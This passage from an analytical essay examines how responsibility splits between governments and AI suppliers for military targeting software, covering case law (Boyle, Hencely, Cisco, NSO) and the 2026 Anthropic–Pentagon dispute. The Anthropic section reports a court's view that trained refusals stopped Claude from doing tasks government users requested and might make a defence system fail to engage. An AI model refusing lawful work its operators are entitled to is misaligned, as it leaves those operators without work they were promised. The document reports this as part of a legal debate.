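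A targeting model affects which building gets bombed, unlike the work of Leamer's mechanic or the baker who supplies the mess hall. Radar is a better comparison, because operators rely on it to identify what is out there. If a company sold a radar that it knew displayed airliners as bombers, and an officer then ordered an airliner shot down, most people would still blame the company. An AI supplier can therefore defend itself by comparison with arms makers only if its product works as described, it has told the buyer about the known faults, and it takes no part in the missions.

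Buyers may also depend more on AI suppliers than air forces did on Ford. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) observes that the state remains legally accountable for military action but increasingly relies on companies for models, computing power, data systems and the screens that officers use, which raises the question of where the decision is really made. If the ministry has full authority but can't inspect the ranking or replace the software, it has less control than people assume when they argue that responsibility passes to the buyer. That doesn't excuse the ministry, which signed the contract, but it makes it harder for the supplier to claim that it only delivered a tool.

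### Would another supplier have stepped in?

A supplier might admit all this and say the sale made no difference, because a competitor would have sold the ministry the same thing. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. The British foreign secretary Philip Hammond used it in 2014, when Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. He called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States.

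If one company refuses to sell, another often would. Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026), an opinion piece by the retired officer Scott Rutter, points out that OpenAI finalised a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exit. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports a survey of commercial AI firms in which nearly 65 percent of participants were comfortable with the Defense Department using AI for lethal purposes, and 11 percent were not. Firms worried more about the cost and difficulty of government contracts than about ethics. However, few of those firms could match the leading models, even if they were willing to sell.

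A replacement is also rarely identical. It may cost more or arrive months later, and there could be fewer strikes in the meantime. Christensen notes that an additional seller can drive down prices, which lets a government buy more weapons. A company could make a difference in this way even if it had ten competitors.

The philosopher Bernard Williams's dilemma about Jim helps to separate good versions of the argument from bad ones. In the original story, Jim can save nineteen of twenty villagers only by killing the other one himself. Many people think he is permitted to do so, partly because the villager he kills would have died anyway. Victor Tadros changed the story so that there is only one villager, who will die in any case, and Jim is offered some jellybeans to kill him. Killing him for the jellybeans seems plainly wrong, although it leaves the villager no worse off.

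A supplier whose only defense is that a competitor would have taken the money is in a similar position to Jim, the man with the jellybeans. Christensen acknowledges that the cases differ because Jim intends to kill, while many arms sellers merely foresee that their customers will. Christensen suggests that the sale may still be wrong because it exploits the victims by treating their danger as an opportunity for profit.

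A supplier that says the competitor's model would have put more bakeries on the list is closer to Jim in the original story. This is a serious argument, because models differ widely in how often they select civilian objects. If the supplier is right, selling may save lives, and blaming it for the deaths that remain would be harsh. But companies usually think their own product is better, so the supplier needs evidence, such as a comparison of both models on the same images. It must also provide the safer product.

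The timing of that evidence also matters. In one of Christensen's cases, the evidence before a sale suggests that nobody else will supply the weapons, but it later emerges that others were offering them. The sale made no difference, but the seller had good reason to think it would. In another case, the evidence showed in advance that the sale would make no difference, but the official who authorised it never looked at it. Christensen thinks this official seems to act wrongly too. A company that learns only after a scandal that competitors were willing to make the sale has the same problem.

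Christensen's main reply is that some sales harm the victims through what they express, and that this harm adds to the physical harm instead of replacing harm another seller would have done. This may matter to protesters who read a British company's name on a gas canister, but it seems to matter less to the families near the bakery, who may never learn which company trained the model.

In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a contribution that others could easily replace is less essential, which lowers *C* but doesn't bring it to zero. If *C* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the earlier example, the blame falls from 30 to 15. This seems about right, because if being replaceable removed all the blame, any one of three willing suppliers could make the sale and be innocent, since either of the others would have made it instead.

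The excuse that a competitor would have taken the contract also covers only the decision to sell. A competitor might well have done so, but that didn't force this company to hide its test results.

### Which duties move with the sale

Asking who has which duty after the sale is more useful than asking whether responsibility as a whole passes to the buyer. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes rules, drawn up by a group under the computer scientist Keith Miller, under which the people who design, develop and deploy a computing system share responsibility for it. These rules are a good start, but they don't tell an official or an engineer what to do. Drinkall calls for clear rules on what operators and designers must each do to prevent, detect and remedy harm. The table gives one possible division of duties, with the best objection to each assignment.

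| Duty | Who has it after the sale | Main reason | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Buyer | It has the authority and knows the operation | The supplier's product suggests some uses and makes others difficult |
| Staffing | Buyer | Only the buyer can hire reviewers and set their hours | The supplier may have promised that the software would save staff |
| Reviewing each target | Buyer | It holds the evidence, much of it secret | The integrator decides what the reviewer sees first |
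| Disclosing known faults | Supplier | It has the test results and other customers' complaints | A long list of warnings can become a way to shed blame |
| Testing the product | Supplier | It knows how the product was made and can repair it | It can't reproduce the conditions of a secret operation |
| Making honest claims | Supplier | Nobody else controls what it tells customers | A professional buyer should know not to trust a sales pitch |
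| Stopping known misuse | Both | Each can withdraw its own contribution | The supplier sees only part of the picture and may stop a lawful operation |

The objections to the buyer's duties show that a supplier can make them harder to carry out, but not that they belong to the supplier. A company that promises, without evidence, that ten reviewers can do the work of 100 is being dishonest, but the ministry still has to check the claim. An integrator that puts the photograph three clicks away has designed a bad product, but the ministry has to notice this in exercises and demand a better one.

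Disclosure shifts responsibility to the buyer only if the buyer can act on it. A warning that "outputs may contain errors" gives the ministry no new information. If the company reports that the model labelled one in five bakeries photographed at night as a military site, the ministry can exclude night images or send the model's labels for them to a second reviewer. If the ministry then changes nothing, it deserves most of the blame. The company may still share some of it if it could have fixed the fault cheaply and chose to write a warning instead.

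Testing is the hardest duty to assign, because usually only the buyer can test the software with its own reviewers and images. The supplier still has to test what it can before the sale and say what it didn't test, because the ministry can't make up for gaps it doesn't know about. If the ministry agrees in writing to do all the testing on satellite images, that part of the duty moves to the ministry. But a developer that knows its model fails on satellite images would still have to say so.

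A professional buyer should be sceptical of sales claims, and a ministry that believes all of them is foolish and perhaps negligent. But the ministry's carelessness doesn't make a false claim acceptable or the seller any less guilty of making it.

A supplier should act when it knows its system is being misused, but it doesn't have to judge every strike, and it would be bad at it. Suspicion isn't enough, because a target list that alarms an engineer may have a good explanation in a file she isn't allowed to read. But if the integrator's staff can see in the software's log that analysts are approving 600 buildings a day after reviewing each for 20 seconds, they don't need a secret file to see the problem, because they know what the exercises showed about short reviews. They should ask the ministry about it and put their concern in writing to an official who can change the pace. Until they get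 an answer, they should refuse to increase the number of nominations.

If the ministry admits the problem and carries on, the company should stop supporting that use of the product. It may have to withdraw in stages and keep the defensive functions running, because switching everything off at once could endanger soldiers who rely on the same software to spot incoming missiles. The ministry has the more urgent duty, because it can slow the reviews down the same day without asking anyone. A developer whose model runs on a network it can't see has no such log, and may have to rely on reports from the integrator or journalists. Once it has good evidence from either, it too has to raise the matter with the ministry, and it shouldn't supply the next version for that use until it gets a satisfactory answer.

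## What does the law assign to the government and to the supplier?

If the families near the bakery hire a lawyer, she has to find a legal rule that somebody broke and a court that can hear the case. The rules for governments are strict, but individuals can rarely enforce them. The rules for suppliers vary by country, and some of the most instructive cases come from American courts.

### The state answers for its armed forces

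The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders (Article 7). The analyst, the commander and the pilot all belong to the armed forces, so the government is still responsible if one of them ignored a procedure or acted on a software recommendation.

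A supplier's staff are not normally a state organ, but their conduct counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental powers, or if the state directed or controlled what they did. Engineers who lower a threshold each morning on an officer's orders might well qualify. The state would then be responsible for their work, but the company could still be liable under other law, because the articles on state responsibility deal only with states.

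Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrong is also responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would have been wrong for it too. If a government exports the targeting system to an ally, knowing that the ally approves strikes on buildings after 20 seconds, that knowledge may be enough under the article's text. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have intended to make the wrong easier, and lawyers still argue about this requirement. A similar question is whether a supplier who regrets every civilian death can be complicit. Lepora and Goodin's formula allows such a supplier to be complicit, but the commentary's intent requirement would make that difficult to establish.

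Whether a state must be at fault to be responsible depends on which rule it broke. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If the ministry allowed 20 seconds to check a building when the strike could have waited until next week, it arguably broke this rule, even though nobody intended to hit a civilian building. If everyone checked carefully and still misidentified the target, many lawyers would say there was no breach.

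In 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check for such mistakes listed the embassy at its old address. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured, and later $28 million for the building. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The committee would probably have reasoned the same way if the information had come from software.

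China could negotiate with Washington, but the families near the bakery may have no government willing to negotiate for them. Foreign courts usually can't try a state for what its armed forces do in war, and American law keeps the government immune from claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime.

### Reviewing a weapon before using it

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a weapon has this duty even if the supplier has already tested it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy, including Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews of weapons.

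The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems as well as weapons. Otherwise, a ministry could call a program that produces a list an intelligence tool and skip the review, because the program injures nobody by itself. Klonowska's reading seems better, because "means or method" is broader than "weapon" and the review is supposed to find unlawful effects before anyone gets hurt. The software's rating also affected what happened to the bakery more than the type of bomb did.

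The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol says that states need only consider the expected use of a weapon, not every possible misuse. For targeting software, the expected use includes the pace, so if officers will have 20 seconds per target, a review that gives them ten minutes doesn't test the system as it will be used. The ministry's lawyers also have to examine updates, which means four reviews a year if the developer delivers a new model every three months. They need the developer's test results to do this, but Article 36 doesn't oblige the developer to hand them over, so the ministry has to require it in the contract.

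### When an honest mistake is not a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. A commander who believed the bakery was a weapons store did not intend to attack a civilian object. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the statute doesn't expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A file with a score of 0.87 makes it easier to convince a court that the belief was honest.

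This way of judging predates software. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges went by the situation as it had appeared to him.

Recklessness may be enough in some courts to convict someone of attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The International Criminal Court has read its statute more strictly, and generally requires the accused to have meant to cause a result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

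Under that wording, the officer who sets the pace of review looks unlikely to be convicted. If exercises have shown that a one-minute review lets 80 wrong targets through per 1,000 nominations, he can be practically certain that some civilians will die. But he doesn't know that any particular target is civilian, and he would gladly remove the wrong ones if he could identify them. A prosecutor would have to persuade the judges that knowing some civilians will die is as bad as knowing that a particular building is civilian. On Himmelreich's account of control over a risk, the officer still bears considerable moral responsibility.

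Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the statute, a military commander is responsible if he knew, or should have known, that forces under his effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a fairly low standard, close to negligence. However, the rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. The analyst committed none if she made an honest mistake, and the software can't commit one. A commander who carelessly runs a process that produces honest mistakes can therefore fall outside the rule.

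The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling this gap with "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations of the law of war even if no one proves a crime. The families would at least get compensation. But a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense, so the proposal works better as a supplement to criminal law than as a substitute.

### The contractor's defence

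American law gives suppliers a defence that looks a lot like transfer of responsibility. It comes from a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, and water pressure can hold such a hatch shut. The government's contract had required a hatch that opened outward. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions, which the legal research service Alexi quotes from a later case:

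1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

The government is immune from suits over its own choice of design, and a suit against the manufacturer would indirectly challenge that choice. The last condition exists because a company might otherwise hide a danger to keep its contract. No statute contains this defence. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2017) tries to base it on the Constitution rather than on judges' discretion to make law.

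Some lower courts extended the defence to nearly everything a contractor did in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), ruling six to three that a contractor can't claim the defence for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor had built a bomb on an American base in Afghanistan, and killed five people when he set it off in 2016. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued the company.

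Justice Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders about wartime decisions. A developer sued over the bakery would do the same, because its best evidence would be the log showing a 20-second review, which the families would also want to see.

### Could a trained model meet the conditions?

Suppose an American company sold the Pentagon the software in the bakery example. The contract requires a model that finds weapons stores with an error rate of no more than 5 percent, and doesn't mention lorries or the time of day. The Supreme Court used a similar example in *Boyle* and repeated it in *Hencely*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because the contract didn't prevent it from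 adding one. The Pentagon didn't ask for a link between lorries and weapons, so the developer would have trouble meeting the first condition.

The defence also generally doesn't cover stock products, such as an ordinary commercial model sold to the military. Whether the defence covers a model made for national security customers, such as Claude Gov, is less clear. The Pentagon tests each version before approving it, but that isn't the same as specifying how the model should behave. An integrator has a stronger defence if officials specified the feature in question, for example a threshold of 0.7 or a screen that shows the rating before the photograph.

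The company can check the second condition by measuring the model's error rate, but a model can meet the required average and still get most images of one kind of building wrong. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes on 2,000 test images, which is exactly 5 percent, and 60 of those mistakes are on the 80 images that show bakeries. The model conforms to the contract but gets three out of four bakeries wrong. If the Pentagon saw that breakdown and accepted the model anyway, the company could argue that the government had approved the risk. If the Pentagon saw only the average, it did not approve that risk.

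The third condition comes closest to the supplier's moral duty to disclose known faults, but it leaves out the moral duty to test for them. As worded, it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A company that finds a fault when testing its model on night images has to report it, but would have nothing to report if it had never run the test. So although the rule removes a reason to hide bad results, suppliers still have a reason not to look for them.

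A developer therefore probably can't use *Boyle* as a defence for tendencies that its model picked up in training, although this argument applies cases about helicopters and air conditioners to AI, and a court might see it differently. Losing the defence wouldn't by itself make the developer liable. The families would still have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the deaths. They would also need an American court to take the case, which could be harder for them than for Hencely and the pilot's father, who were Americans suing over American servicemen.

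### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Foreign victims have also sued suppliers, accusing them of helping governments break international law. In 2011, members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement sued the American technology company Cisco over the "Golden Shield", a Chinese surveillance system. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), they alleged that Cisco had aided torture and forced labour by developing technology that let China identify and arrest them.

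The plaintiffs accused Cisco of much more than selling a general product that somebody misused. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, summarised their claim that Cisco's engineers in California had built the system to recognise patterns in Falun Gong members' internet use, and that Cisco had promised in its marketing to serve the campaign against them. KSAT's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco's lawyer told the justices that the company "vigorously disputes" the allegation that it knew about the torture.

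The Supreme Court ended the suit in June 2026, 15 years after it began, before any court had decided who was right. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new kinds of claims under it, because that is a job for Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture. That law applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, and the majority held that this doesn't include people who only help.

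David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). A company that tailors a system to a foreign government's repression now faces much less risk from victims' lawsuits in American courts. But the article's title is a little strong, since Congress could still pass a law against this kind of help, and other laws may cover parts of it.

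The ruling would have been the same whether or not the allegations against Cisco are true. If Cisco knew the purpose, customised the product and kept upgrading it, as alleged, it was deeply complicit by any of the moral standards described so far; if not, it may have done little wrong.

### NSO and its government customers

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that secretly takes messages, contacts and screenshots from a phone. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, alleging that the company had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones and other devices.

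NSO came close to arguing that responsibility passes to the buyer. It said that it licensed Pegasus to governments, which operated it themselves, and that it provided only advice and technical support. It also claimed immunity from the suit as an agent of those governments. Morally, the immunity claim weakens the defence that NSO was only a supplier, because if it was acting for the governments, it took part in what they did.

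Forrest (2021), writing for a federal appeals court in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies*, rejected NSO's claim of immunity. Under American law, a company can have a foreign state's immunity only if it belongs to that state in some sense, for example as one of its organs or because the state owns most of it, so working for governments isn't enough.

NSO's argument that its customers were the ones acting also failed. WhatsApp's lawyers said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the trial court found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract. In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also penalised NSO for failing to hand over its source code in a usable form.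 NSO had let only Israeli citizens see the code, and only in Israel. A supplier that says its customer was in control should be able to show how the product works, and its claim is hard to believe if it keeps that secret.

In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. The judge cut this to $4 million, CyberScoop reports, because there were not yet enough cases on unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025), or about $3,200 per device. NSO has appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

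The money goes to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones NSO's customers searched. Some of those people also sued, but American courts dismissed their cases because the people or events were foreign. The plaintiffs included the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and a group of Salvadoran journalists, whose case an appeals court revived in 2025. NSO lost to WhatsApp because Pegasus went through WhatsApp's servers without permission. The WhatsApp case would hardly help the nurse who keeps missing her flights, because a company whose model analyzes data that an agency already has doesn't break into anything. But it does make it harder for suppliers to claim a foreign customer's immunity as their own.

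### What the Geneva talks cover

The November 2026 agreement on autonomous weapons won't settle these questions soon. It gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegations compromised on the word "develop" because some refused to "negotiate".

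About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The UN talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

Decision-support systems seem to fall outside the talks. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the Red Cross still treats the decision as the operator's if an operator picks the target and orders the shot. By this test, the bakery strike was a human decision, and so is every decision to approve a name from Lavender after 20 seconds.

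The experts could address software that recommends targets, for example by setting a minimum standard for human review. That seems unlikely, because they need consensus and major powers already oppose binding rules for the weapons themselves. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ordinary law of war still applies, including the duty to verify targets, but it doesn't specify how long verification should take.

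### Immune but not innocent

Whether a dismissed lawsuit shows that a supplier did nothing wrong depends on why the court dismissed it, though suppliers sometimes treat dismissal as proof. The Cisco suit failed because of limits on who may create a legal claim, and the journalists' suits failed because of where people lived or events took place. Those reasons are unrelated to what the companies knew or did.

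*Boyle* is different because its conditions do concern the supplier's conduct. A company that built what the government specified, and warned it about the danger, has a decent moral case as well as a legal one. But if the ministry insists on a screen that hides the photographs, and the integrator builds it after warning in writing that officers will miss civilians, the integrator would probably be immune under American law and still be partly to blame. Most of the blame would be the ministry's, but the integrator knew what was likely to happen and could have refused.

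The law can also hold a party liable when it is not morally to blame. In many American states, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a manufacturing defect even if it took every reasonable care, because it can bear the cost more easily than the victim can. A government that compensates victims' families after a careful but mistaken strike may also be paying without being to blame.

Courts often have good reasons to stay out of such cases. The evidence is secret, the events happened abroad, and a judge in California is badly placed to direct a war or foreign policy. These are reasons to doubt that a court should decide, but they have no bearing on whether the supplier was at fault. A company that never expects to face the families in court has even more reason to investigate its own part in the strike, because it may be the only party with both the test results and the ability to understand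 them.

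## May a supplier limit what a government does with its model?

A developer that shares responsibility for what a ministry does with its model can limit that use before the sale by writing restrictions into the contract. Anthropic had such terms with the Pentagon, and the two publicly disagreed over them in early 2026. The August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this happened, and most of the facts in it are undisputed.

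### From a contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody at the Pentagon had called those restrictions a security risk.

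That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the military and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to this policy.

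Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traded draft wording by email from December to early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

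Those two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the August ruling, took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

### Reliability and conscience

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its proposed limits. One was its belief that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

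The other reason was conscience. Anthropic told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. It added that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

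Some of these reasons last longer than others. A limit based on reliability should end once tests show that the model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon could run those tests itself. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if it had named the error rate at which it would drop the limit on weapons. A more reliable model doesn't remove an objection of conscience, and it might make mass surveillance more worrying.

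### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His post contains insults, but it also raises a serious argument. Soldiers plan around their tools, so they need to know before an operation starts that those tools will work. If a supplier can decide that a lawful use is unacceptable, commanders have to guess how the supplier will interpret its own terms, and people may die if they guess wrong.

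The best evidence for a veto comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the two limits. Suppose 200 armed drones are approaching a base at night, too fast for officers to approve each shot, and the commander wants a system built on Claude to direct the guns. By his account, the military would have to call Anthropic for permission first. A company can reasonably decline to supply a tool for that job, but it shouldn't want to decide such requests during an attack. An exception for defending bases, agreed in advance, would have been much better.

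Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show what concerned the executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use.

The two sides still describe the limits differently. On 20 November 2026, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed. Michael may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind. The final disagreement in February was about only two uses.

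### The ban and the war with Iran

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

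The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude to support American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. The phase-out period allowed this, but it is awkward for officials who had called Claude a possible tool for sabotage. A defender of the ban could reply that no armed force can replace such a system in the first week of a war, and that this dependence is why a supplier's limits are dangerous. Both points seem right. By November, Michael said, the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities.

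The continued use of its model matters more for Anthropic's responsibility than the dispute does. The company had refused two uses but was still contributing to a third, the selection of targets for people to approve.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. The law used for that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that Anthropic did not fit that definition, because it had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them. She also held that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors all dealings with the company.

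The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic would have had little basis to sue if the Pentagon had simply bought another model.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

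Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState), but that its motive was irrelevant under this law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority pointed out that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would fail to engage.

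By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had raised this at the May hearing, saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". This is the best part of the government's case, because the Pentagon can test the model it has but not the next one it will need, and the developer decides how to train that one.

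Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In the same way, a school rule against stealing, forging or otherwise altering exam papers wouldn't apply to a teacher who corrects a misprint. Henderson warned that any contractor with lawful restrictions that the Pentagon disliked would now have to give in or risk being treated as a national security threat.

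Her reading seems better. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, a developer manipulates a model whether it trains the model to answer a request or to refuse it, so the word hardly distinguishes a dangerous supplier from a safe one. The National Law Review article, a law firm's advice to contractors, notes that a software company could qualify merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

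The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term. The court noted that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety, and had still wanted to do business with the company after it published articles calling for limits. The motive matters a great deal morally. A government that drops a supplier because its product doesn't meet the need is using its authority as a buyer, but one that punishes a supplier for criticism discourages other companies from reporting what they know about their own models. The public then loses one of its few sources of information about secret programmes.

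On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November, so the designation remained in force.

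### What other suppliers did

Google faced a similar choice over Project Maven in 2018. Thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company let its contract lapse, but Maven continued because Palantir took over. After the protest, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google's managers had made this pledge themselves and could withdraw it, which they did in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

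OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic being excluded. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons. It would also keep the models on its own cloud service, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it announced more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's arrangement works.

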